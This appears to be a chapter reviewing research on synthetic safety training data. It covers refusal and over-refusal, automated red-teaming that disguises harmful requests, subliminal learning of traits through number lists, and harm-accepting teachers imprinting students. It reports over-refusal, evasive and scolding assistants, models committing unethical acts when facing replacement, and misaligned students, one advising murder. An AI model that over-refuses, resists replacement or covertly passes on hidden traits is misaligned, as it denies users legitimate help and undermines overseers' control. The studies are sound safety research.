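The first part is the ordinary supervised loss. The second part grows as the student assigns the toxic response a higher probability. A toxic token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.92 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.04. The second sum starts at the first position where the two responses differ, so the student is not penalised for a shared opening.

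With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, the score on the harm questions of the same multiple-choice test rose from 74.14 to 98.28, whether or not the training used the toxic responses. The helpfulness score stayed at 81.36 with the toxic responses but fell to 76.27 after training on safe responses alone. Xu, Nan and colleagues conclude that training only on safe examples reduces usefulness. This is plausible, but the scores fit a test of 59 questions, which would make the drop three questions. The evidence on safety is stronger. A program that disguises harmful requests succeeded 29.37% of the time against the untuned model, 5.06% against Meta's own chat version and 0.51% against the PT-ALIGN version.

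### Refusal, redirection and partial answers

"Safe response" covers several quite different behaviours. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they are depressed and asks about ways to end their life. A model might supply methods, say that such requests are against its policy, or decline but offer support and a crisis line number. The second and third responses are equally harmless, but only the third helps the user.

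Reflection uses definitions of this kind to evaluate its Beam model:

| Response | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing of substance, though possibly reasons or an offer of other help |
| Redirection | Real help with a different goal, such as safety information |
| Partial answer | Part of what the user asked for, or a general version without the details |

An offer of help counts as redirection only if the response also provides that help. Even with these definitions, people often disagree. Three annotators labelled each of 600 responses, and their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.8 when Reflection counted refusal and redirection as one category.

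Partial answers to harmful requests are the hardest to judge. A general account of how a class of poisons affects the body may be safe, or it may give a would-be poisoner the information they lacked. Reflection counts every partial answer to a harmful request as a failure, while acknowledging that some are safe. This rule is sensible for a cautious test, but a developer who used it to choose training responses would teach the student never to give a careful partial answer, even when that is the best response.

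### When the teacher's refusals become the targets

A single teacher tends to refuse in much the same words every time. A student trained on those refusals quickly learns to produce one stock sentence in response to thousands of different prompts, but that sentence doesn't explain why a request was harmful or suggest what else might help.

In *AURORA-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) built safety data for a multilingual model. They took the first message from each of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, kept those that fell within their list of serious risks, and added prompts made by filling templates from lists of actions and objects. GPT-4 then wrote the responses, most of which were "evasive", a single sentence saying it could not assist with the request.

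The Aurora-M team had the model they were training expand GPT-4's short refusals into fuller responses. Volunteers from the team then edited the results or discarded unsafe ones. The finished dataset has about 5,000 pairs. Aurora-M was less likely to comply with the prompts because it only had to continue a text that already contained GPT-4's refusal. The student's explanations therefore come more from Aurora-M and the human editors than from GPT-4.

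The team's own test scores a response −2 if it is harmful, 1 if it is harmless but unhelpful, and 2 if it is harmless and helpful, so a model that refused everything would get half the maximum score. Training on the new data made Aurora-M considerably less harmful, even in German, which the project had not targeted. But Nakamura and colleagues compared it with the model before this training, not with one trained on GPT-4's original refusals, so the test does not show how much the expansion helped.

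Raters can also make a model evasive. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowd workers chose the more harmless of two responses, and refusing to engage was always a safe choice. The resulting assistant often declined to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In examples that Sun and colleagues reprint, it would not answer an ordinary question about why so many Black and Brown people are in prison.

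For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues told the workers who compared the finished models to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They found that the new model was almost never evasive, and attributed the old model's evasiveness mainly to the earlier ratings. With too much reinforcement learning, however, the new model began to scold users, or to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-teaming prompts.

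### Over-refusal and paired prompts

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Suppose 1,000 training prompts contain the word "kill" and the teacher refuses 980 of them. A student that refuses every prompt containing the word will match the teacher on 98% of them, so it gets little training signal for distinguishing harmless uses, such as killing a frozen computer program.

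Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Adding a few hundred safety examples to the instruction data, about 3% of the total, made LLaMA models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models start refusing safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. The useful amount of safety data is therefore small, at least for models of that generation.

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. If every harmful request containing the word "kill" has a harmless counterpart, a student that refuses every request containing the word is right only half the time, so it has to rely on what the user wants. XSTest and OR-Bench use similar prompts to test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, while OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written prompts that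 seem harmful but are not.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) generates its prompts in pairs. It gives Qwen 3.6-27B a written statement of how an assistant should behave, adapted in part from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The model invents 935 scenarios and turns them into pairs of almost identical tasks that differ in one fact that changes the right behaviour, such as whether someone has authorised the action. It also writes criteria for grading the responses, and checks that the criteria are consistent and follow the statement. If Qwen already passes both tasks easily, it has to write a harder pair.

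This produced 7,137 pairs. For supervised training, Qwen answers each task 16 times with the statement in its prompt, and SIGMA keeps the best answer that fully complies. Qwen then trains on these answers without the statement. This is self-training, since Qwen is the prompt writer, teacher, judge and student.

Results from before and after the supervised training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
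| Carrying out harmful tasks with tools (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Completing similar harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Unethical acts when facing replacement (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest (lower is better) | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (higher is better) | 85.2 | 82.0 |

The second row is better evidence than the fourth that paired prompts can correct over-refusal. On 250 prompts, 1.2% is three refusals and 0.8% is two, and a version trained with reinforcement learning had four (1.6%). Qwen hardly over-refused to begin with, so the experiment shows only that this kind of safety training doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

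Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues also trained Qwen on 1,900 curated examples that relied on two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The rate of unethical acts fell only to 27.2, and the model got worse at the harmless tool tasks. Outside teachers are apparently not essential for good harmlessness data if the student is already a capable assistant. But the two datasets also differ in size and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher.

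### Prompts that follow the student's failures

A fixed set of red-teaming prompts becomes less useful as training proceeds. If 20% of the prompts draw a harmful response at first and only 2% do later, 98 of every 100 test something the student already does well. Newer methods therefore generate new prompts throughout training, aimed at the student's current weaknesses.

Saha and colleagues automate this with Self-MOA, a method they tested on four models with one to two billion parameters. They first removed the models' safety training by tuning them on harmful questions and answers, so that any safe behaviour afterwards had to come from the new method. Each of 15 rounds then starts with 1,000 prompts. One model rewrites them into new attacks, a second disguises their purpose, and the target model answers each several times. Two outside models score the answers for safety and helpfulness.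 The two attacking models are then trained on the attacks that drew an answer both unsafe and helpful, and the target is trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

Saha and colleagues report that Self-MOA improved safety by 12.41% compared with a human-supervised dataset of about 70,000 examples, while helpfulness held up. It needed as little as an eleventh of that data. The models' continued helpfulness is somewhat surprising, because Self-MOA weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01 during training. Since no teacher writes the target answers, the students are less likely to inherit one model's way of refusing, but they may inherit the blind spots of the models that score them.

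Reflection used a similar cycle for Beam. In each round it trained a model, looked for prompts that led to harmful answers or over-refusal, and added those prompts to the data. The final mix covers direct and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that look harmful. Safety examples make up only 1.6% of the supervised data for Beam's safety-focused intermediate model.

To get the responses, Reflection gave a model the safety policy with each request and sampled several answers with their reasoning. A judge removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning, weighing the issues in general terms instead of reciting the policy. The training data omitted the policy, just as Dromedary's had omitted its rules.

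Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones on Reflection's own test. People wrote the test's 1,500 conversations, which cover 15 kinds of harm, and about half of them include attempts to get around the model's limits. The averages hide a wide range:

| Request | Desired response | Beam's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
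| Borderline but acceptable | Answer | 70.8% |
| Borderline and harmful | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Beam refuses nearly three in ten borderline requests that it should answer, and it fails on about one in eight clearly harmless ones. The harmless requests in the test all concern sensitive subjects, so they are much harder than everyday requests. On 100,000 ordinary WildChat prompts, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, about the same as other open models, and some of those refusals and redirections may have been appropriate.

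How much the failures matter depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's requests are harmless but sensitive, and 0.5% are harmful. At Beam's average rates, the assistant would wrongly refuse 0.93% of all requests and wrongly answer 0.06%, or about 17 mistaken refusals for every harmful answer. A harmful answer can do far more damage than a mistaken refusal, so choosing the right balance requires judging how much harm each error does as well as how often it happens.

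Reinforcement learning raised the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The training mix at that stage had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, which may partly explain the shift. Merging the two intermediate models into the final Beam then reversed much of it, lowering the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%.

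Over-refusal also depended on model size. In early experiments with the same data, increasing the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7%, but also reduced correct handling of harmful requests by 3.1%. Larger models are apparently better at telling similar requests apart. A developer who uses a large company's recipe to train a small student may therefore get much more over-refusal from the same examples.

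### When the teacher won't write the prompts

A model that refuses dangerous requests may also refuse to write them, which would complicate the simplest pipeline, where one well-behaved teacher writes everything, including the red-teaming prompts. Most of these projects found a way around this. Bai and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used base models, Xu, Nan and colleagues used models without safety training, and Saha and colleagues removed the safety training first. Reflection bought some of its prompts from companies that employ human writers. SIGMA uses an ordinary assistant but asks it for ethical dilemmas, which it has less reason to refuse than a list of harmful requests.

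The teacher would probably refuse more often in some categories than in others. Suppose a developer asks it for 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories, and it writes 95% of them for nine categories but only 5% for chemical weapons. The dataset then has 8,600 prompts, but only 50 of them concern one of the worst risks. The developer would have to count the prompts in each category to see the gap.

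The teacher might also write a milder prompt than it was asked for, such as a question about why a substance is dangerous. This is harder to detect because the category looks full. A dataset that labels such questions as harmful and pairs them with refusals trains the student to over-refuse, and it still lacks the truly dangerous requests.

A base model avoids most of this, but it can only imitate the attacks in its examples and its training text. Newer base models may also refuse more often, because some developers now include assistants' answers in base training, as with Olmo 3, and these could well include refusals. Human writers can fill specific gaps if the developer chooses them for their expertise, but they cost more, and someone has to look after their welfare.

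It therefore makes sense to use different models to write the prompts and to answer them, as with ordinary instruction data. The writer has to produce varied red-teaming prompts without refusing, and the teacher has to answer them safely without being evasive. The developer also has to keep the writer's toxic text out of the training targets, because the student would learn to produce it.

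## Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can inherit its teacher's behaviour even when toxic text is kept out of the training answers. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from teacher-written data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Nature published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, a student came to prefer owls after training only on lists of numbers.

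A student that picks up its teacher's stock phrases or way of refusing is copying content that a reader can see in the answers. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes data poisoning as an attacker planting malicious examples to damage a model or give it a hidden trigger. Subliminal learning, by contrast, can happen by accident, although an attacker could use it.

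Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many topics after training on a narrow task. In *Lecture 20*, the notes for an MIT class, Syla and Li (2026) give the example of a model that is trained only on insecure code and then gives more harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Anyone who checked that training data would see that the code was bad, whereas in subliminal learning the data looks the same to a reader whether or not the teacher has the trait.

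### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continued short sequences of numbers, adding up to ten numbers of at most three digits.
3. A script discarded every response that was not a plain list of numbers in the requested format. The researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
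4. They trained the original GPT-4.1 nano on these responses, without the system prompt, and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The model named the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano generated without the owl prompt showed no such rise, so training on number lists alone does not explain the change. Results were similar for other animals and for favourite trees.

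The training data looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with an owl prompt. When asked to continue 817, 53, 29, 751, 372, the model repeated those five numbers and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

Cloud and colleagues searched their data for hidden clues to the trait and found none. Another language model could not identify the trait by reading the numbers, and neither could the student model when it saw the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Shuffling the numbers across responses, which keeps every number but breaks up the sequences, removed most of the effect. In GPT-4.1 nano, at least, the teacher did not pass on its preference for owls simply by using certain numbers more often.

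Number lists gave the strongest effect, but the preference also passed through Python code, even after a language model had filtered out solutions with subtle references to the animal.

In a more worrying version, the researchers made the teacher misaligned by training it on insecure code. It wrote number lists, and the script also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students gave misaligned answers to open questions almost 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and under 1% for students of other teachers. The misaligned teacher also wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and solutions that a judge model found misaligned, but students trained on the rest still became misaligned. The title of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one student's answer.

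The effect is less reliable in open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only a few animals, such as cats and pandas. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, produced it for several more by changing the training settings. The share of answers naming the wolf, for instance, rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the share was only 12.9% when they tested it with an empty one. Testing a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training can therefore miss a trait it has.

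More mundane traits also transfer. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tests a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions and reports transfer in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a different base model from the student's. Students generally picked up the trait only when they shared the teacher's base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, but OpenAI had apparently trained both from the same initial weights.

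Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition more finely with Pythia, a set of small open models built for research. Some versions have the same random initial weights but saw their training text in a different order. The researchers trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those whose preference for the target animal was higher than that of every control student:

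| Teacher and student have | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The same initial weights, but a different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and a different order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even 19% is far more than chance would produce, so the shared start is not strictly necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The strength of the effect seems to depend on sharing the whole base model, not just its initial random weights. In a second model family, OLMo, models that shared only their initial weights showed no larger a rise than models that shared neither weights nor training text (medians of 2.1 and 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 for the same model).

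### Why training on numbers can change the answer about owls

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights θ, and the teacher then takes a small training step towards liking owls. Its weights become θ + εd, where d is the direction of the step and ε is a small number. For any prompt x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by

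ε J(x) d

The student now takes a small gradient step to reduce this difference, measured as a squared error. Its weights move by

c ε J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where c is a positive constant. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's direction d is

c ε |J(x) d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt x is about. If the teacher's step lowered its loss on questions about owls, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if x doesn't mention owls. The loss stays the same if the teacher's step didn't change its outputs on x.

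A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its score for a certain number is a + b, and its score for owls is 2a. The teacher raises a by 0.1, so its owl score rises by 0.2 and its number score by 0.1. The student trains only on the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises each by 0.05 to match it. The student's owl score then rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's, although no example involved owls. In an unrelated model, the owl score might be −2a, and the same training would lower it by 0.1.

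Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image network. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student on images of random noise to match only a few extra teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student recognised more than half of the digits in a standard test, but only if it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

### Assumptions that ordinary training breaks

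The theorem covers a single tiny step, but ordinary training takes thousands of larger ones. J(x) changes during training, so the guarantee doesn't apply after the first step. The theorem also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs, not on a filtered sample of its text.

The main owl experiment breaks the theorem's assumptions in a more basic way. A teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so the difference d is zero and the theorem, taken literally, predicts nothing. The theorem fits the misaligned teacher better because that model's weights had changed, but it still gives only the direction in which the student moves, and that movement could be too small to affect any answer.

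Developers also seldom use plain gradient steps on all the weights. Most of these experiments use Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA.

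LoRA makes it easier for a student to pick up traits from unrelated data, but a developer cannot rely on avoiding this effect by training all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with full fine-tuning and plain gradient steps, though they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. In larger models, full fine-tuning probably needs far more than the 10,000 examples that Nief and colleagues used to produce the effect.

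### Tokens where teachers disagree

The theorem does not show which parts of the data carry the trait. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that some tokens are entangled, so a model that becomes more likely to write "owl" also becomes more likely to write a particular number, such as 087. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* and found that students still picked up the trait when trained only on tokens not entangled with it.

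Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, positions in a response where two teachers, given the same preceding text, would choose different next tokens. Suppose an owl teacher and a cat teacher both continue "412, 533," and both would write 654 next. The student can't learn from that number which teacher wrote it. If the owl teacher would then write 287 and the cat teacher 901, the next position is a divergence token. Only a small fraction of tokens are divergence tokens, but when the researchers left them out of the loss, the student no longer picked up the trait.

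This test is strong evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why a choice between 287 and 901 should affect the answer to a question about animals, or settle whether the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's responses, then drew random numbers with those frequencies. These random lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. The OLMo result is closer to what Cloud and colleagues found when they shuffled the numbers. Models apparently differ in how much of the signal lies in which numbers appear and how much in their order.

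Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that the data as a whole can identify the teacher's prompt. Write s* for that prompt and s for any other. The expected loss of the original model on the teacher's responses, when its own prompt is s, is

L(s) = H + KL(teacher with s* ‖ model with s)

H is the randomness in the teacher's responses and does not depend on s. The second term is zero when s = s* and positive whenever the two prompts lead to different probabilities. For Qwen, the average loss was 0.410 with the true animal prompt and 0.523 with no prompt. A student can lower its loss by behaving as if it had the prompt, which includes liking the animal.

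Training does not always lead the student to this solution. Hu and colleagues recovered the animal even from data that had not changed the student's preference. When they trained only the student's embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, some models that had shown no subliminal learning began to show it. If a student does not pick up a trait, that is therefore weak evidence that the data does not carry it.

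### A steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that the next layer works on. Researchers can shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student, both from number prompts:

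v(teacher) = mean activations with the trait prompt − mean activations with a neutral prompt

v(student) = mean activations after training − mean activations before training

During training, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. The cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 in control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

Further experiments tested whether the vectors cause the transfer. When the teacher wrote the numbers with its vector removed but the trait prompt still in place, the students picked up almost none of the trait. They did pick it up when the vector was added in place of the prompt. In a trained student, undoing the change along its own vector removed over half of the trait.

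The account also explains why some animals transfer and others don't. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the vector to an untrained Qwen model and measured how often it named the animal. This predicted fairly well how much a student would pick up (a correlation of 0.75). The vector had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and neither did training. Because models represent the same animal differently, a vector need not affect one model's numbers the way it affects another's. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

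If a system prompt acts mostly like a fixed vector, it is almost the same as a small change to the model's weights. That would bring the prompted owl teacher closer to the case the theorem covers. But the vector does not explain the whole effect, since adding the student's vector to the untrained Qwen model produced a weaker preference for cats than training did.

It is also unclear how much the student learns to like cats, rather than just picking up the idea of a cat. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the usual tests cannot distinguish the two, because every teacher favours its animal. Blank and colleagues report that students never name the cat as their least favourite animal, which is some evidence for a real preference.

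### Noise in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between owls and numbers is semantic or an accident of one model's weights. A teacher that loves cats, for example, might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Other models trained on similar text could share a semantic link like this one.

To decide between these, they added random noise to the weights before making the teacher and the student, which both used the same noisy copy. Each weight matrix W became

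W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the spread of its values, ε is random noise and σ is 0.10 for Gemma 2B and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the links were meaningful, noise should blur them and weaken the transfer. If they were accidental, noise should add more of them. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds.

The result favours accidental links, which explain why the starting model matters, since two unrelated models would not share the same links. But noise could also strengthen transfer in other ways, such as by making the models easier to change through training. Hadley and Gultepe did not give the teacher and the student different noise, which would have shown whether transfer depends on the links being shared. They acknowledge that noise may not be the main cause in ordinary models.

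Some results seem to fit a meaningful link better than an accidental one. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a teacher that liked wolves often named the wolverine, and students of a teacher that liked dragonflies often liked bees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that students become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. However, the student's own associations could explain this. If accidental links push a student towards wolves, it may also name the wolverine because it already associates the two animals.

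### Prompted and steered teachers

The two accounts conflict over teachers with a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers with a steering vector. The steered teachers' students reproduced the vector at the layer where the researchers had added it. The prompted teachers' students showed no such match, although they liked the animal about as much as the other students did, or more. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student and trained only a steering vector on the data. This worked well with data from steered teachers but failed with data from prompted ones. Blank and colleagues would expect it to work with the prompted teachers' data.

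The results may conflict partly because the groups built their vectors differently. Blank and colleagues compared a prompt about loving cats with a neutral prompt while the model was handling numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used the request "Tell me about" an animal, which captures the subject of cats more than a liking for them, so a poor match with that vector is not very surprising. The failure of the trained vector is harder to explain. The groups used different models for their main tests, and Hadley and Gultepe tried only one layer in each model. For now, a single vector seems to describe the effect well in Qwen, but perhaps not in every model.

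### Many small pushes

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general account that leaves out the inner workings of the model. They assume that the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s is approximately an inner product of two vectors:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

One vector depends only on the system prompt and the other only on the example. This property is called log-linearity. Earlier measurements by some of the same researchers support it as an approximation when the vectors have around 10,000 dimensions. Subtracting the case with no system prompt, written ∅, gives

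log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

The left side measures how much the prompt "You really love owls" raises the probability of a response. It must be positive on average for responses the owl teacher wrote, because the teacher sampled them with that prompt. On average, then, each example points slightly in the owl direction. Syla and Li also assume that training mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default behaviour, and leaves ψ almost unchanged. Under this assumption, the student ends up acting as if it had the owl prompt.

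Suppose each example pushes the student 0.01 towards a preference for owls, plus a random push of about 0.1 in either direction. A single example carries almost no information about the trait. Over 10,000 examples, the consistent pushes add up to 100 and the random ones to only about 10. A person or a judge model usually inspects examples one at a time, and so would miss the effect.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this account without having a teacher write anything. They took an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. They scored every pair by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the better response, and kept the pairs with the highest scores. When they selected pairs using the system prompt "respond in Spanish", the student trained on them answered in Spanish, even though the data contained no Spanish. The method also worked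 for a liking for an animal and for the persona of an evil ruler.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, took this further with numbers drawn uniformly at random. They estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming, say, the elephant. Leaving some numbers out of the loss according to these estimates changed the model's favourite animal. The most useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of a model trained from different random seeds, which supports Hadley and Gultepe's view that the links are accidents.

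### How far the accounts agree

The accounts mostly describe different parts of one process. Divergence tokens are the places in the data where the teacher's trait affects its choices. Log-linearity explains how these slight effects add up across the data, and the steering vector describes the resulting change inside the student. The noise experiment concerns why numbers and owls are connected at all. In all four accounts, the signal lies in the teacher's choices among acceptable outputs, so removing references to the trait does not remove the signal.

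The two explanations disagree most clearly about whether a trait can pass to an unrelated student. If the connections are accidents of one model's weights, it should not. Log-linearity allows it, because Aden-Ali and colleagues expect different models to have similar vectors ψ for the same example, and the data they selected worked across model families. Both explanations could be right about different data. A choice between 287 and 901 probably reflects little except one model's quirks, whereas a choice between two ordinary English answers also reflects associations that most models learn.

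### A dataset written within one family

Suppose a company uses its current assistant to expand the 175 Self-Instruct seeds and answer all 52,000 prompts, then trains its next assistant on the results. The two assistants fully meet the shared-start condition if they come from the same base model, but probably don't if the next one is built on a new base model, even if the product keeps its name.

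The teacher and student often share a base model. Reflection used earlier checkpoints of Beam to write answers for later ones, and Gemma 2 2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version. This can also happen between organisations without anyone planning it. Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM were all fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, so a dataset written by one could carry hidden traits to another.

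Any trait that tuning added to the teacher could pass to the student. If an earlier checkpoint had learned to flatter users or to cheat on coding tasks, its answers about recipes and geography might carry some of that to the next model. Filtering out flattering answers would not stop it. Adding more prompts would not help either, because every answer from the same teacher pushes the student in the same direction. The 52,000 examples are already five times the number in the owl experiment.

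Some safety pipelines closely resemble the owl experiment. Dromedary's developers generated its training answers with 16 rules in the prompt, then removed the rules before training, just as the owl student trained without the owl prompt. Subliminal learning might explain part of Dromedary's improvement on questions about harm, but its developers did not test for this, and some of the answers may have visibly reflected the rules.

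The size of the risk is uncertain. The experiments use teachers with a single, very strong trait, and most test for it in the student with one-word answers. A real assistant has many weaker traits, some of which the student would pick up anyway from visible content. Nobody has measured how much a full Self-Instruct dataset passes on beyond its visible content when the teacher and student are from the same model family.

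### A dataset written for an unrelated student

Alpaca's teacher was an OpenAI model, while Alpaca itself was built on a base model from Meta. The theorem doesn't guarantee any transfer between different base models, and the number experiments suggest that little would transfer through data as bare as a list of digits.

But a Self-Instruct dataset consists mostly of ordinary prose, which leaves more room for the teacher's preferences to show. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that students from three different model families came to favour a particular leader, place or religion after training on normal-looking answers to open-ended prompts. It does not call this effect strictly subliminal, because the text still contained associations with the favoured subject. When the student is unrelated to the teacher, the main concern is therefore associations that a reader could find but would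 probably overlook.

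## Inheritance across model families and attempts to remove it

Suppose two teachers answer the same science questions correctly and differ only in how they weigh a risk to people against an operational goal, such as a faster delivery schedule. One usually accepts the risk, and the other avoids it more often. There is good reason to expect that students trained on their answers won't inherit this difference. A worked solution in chemistry has nothing to do with delivery schedules, and students with a different base model from their teacher lack the shared starting point that makes subliminal learning strong.

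Tang and Yen (2026) ran this experiment in *Imprinting*, and the students differed. They use "imprinting" to mean a lasting shift in a student's behaviour that depends on which teacher wrote otherwise matched training answers.

### Correct answers from opposed teachers

Tang and Yen made both teachers from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. They trained one copy to accept harm and another to avoid it, using the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. Neither copy changed significantly in general knowledge, instruction following or how often it complied with harmful requests. A control copy, trained on neutral choices such as how to write a date, avoided harm about as often as the original model.

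All four models then answered science and reasoning questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every model had answered it correctly at least once, which left 6,943 of 16,364 questions. They trained separate students on the answers of the original model, the harm-accepting copy and the harm-avoiding copy. The students therefore saw the same questions with correct answers, and the only difference was which model had written them.

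The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. None shares a base model with the teachers, but Qwen2.5 has the same developer and vocabulary as the teachers, so Ministral and Granite are cleaner tests of transfer between families.

The main test was ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, new routes would halve a delivery fleet's travel times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Granite chose the new routes after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers and kept the safe ones after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. The table gives the share of such scenarios in which each model avoided harm:

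| Model | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |

The teachers scored 24.9%, 50.6% and 56.3%, a gap of 31.4 points, and the students reproduced between half and nearly nine tenths of that gap. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice with different random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The table shows the largest gap from three runs for both models, but the gap was in the same direction in every run.

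Granite's row shows how a developer could miss the problem. After training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, Granite avoided harm slightly more often than before. A developer who compared only those two scores would conclude that the data had done no damage, although training on the original teacher's answers would have brought the score to 44.7%.

More harm avoidance also had a drawback. When only property was at risk, the harm-avoiding teacher's Qwen2.5 student put the goal first 85.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the harm-accepting teacher's student. Some of the shift therefore reflects general caution about pursuing goals.

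The effect was weaker with teachers made in the same way from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Those teachers differed by 26.8 points, but the gap between their students was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. A family connection doesn't explain it, because the Mistral teachers affected Qwen2.5 more than they affected Ministral, which has the same developer as those teachers.

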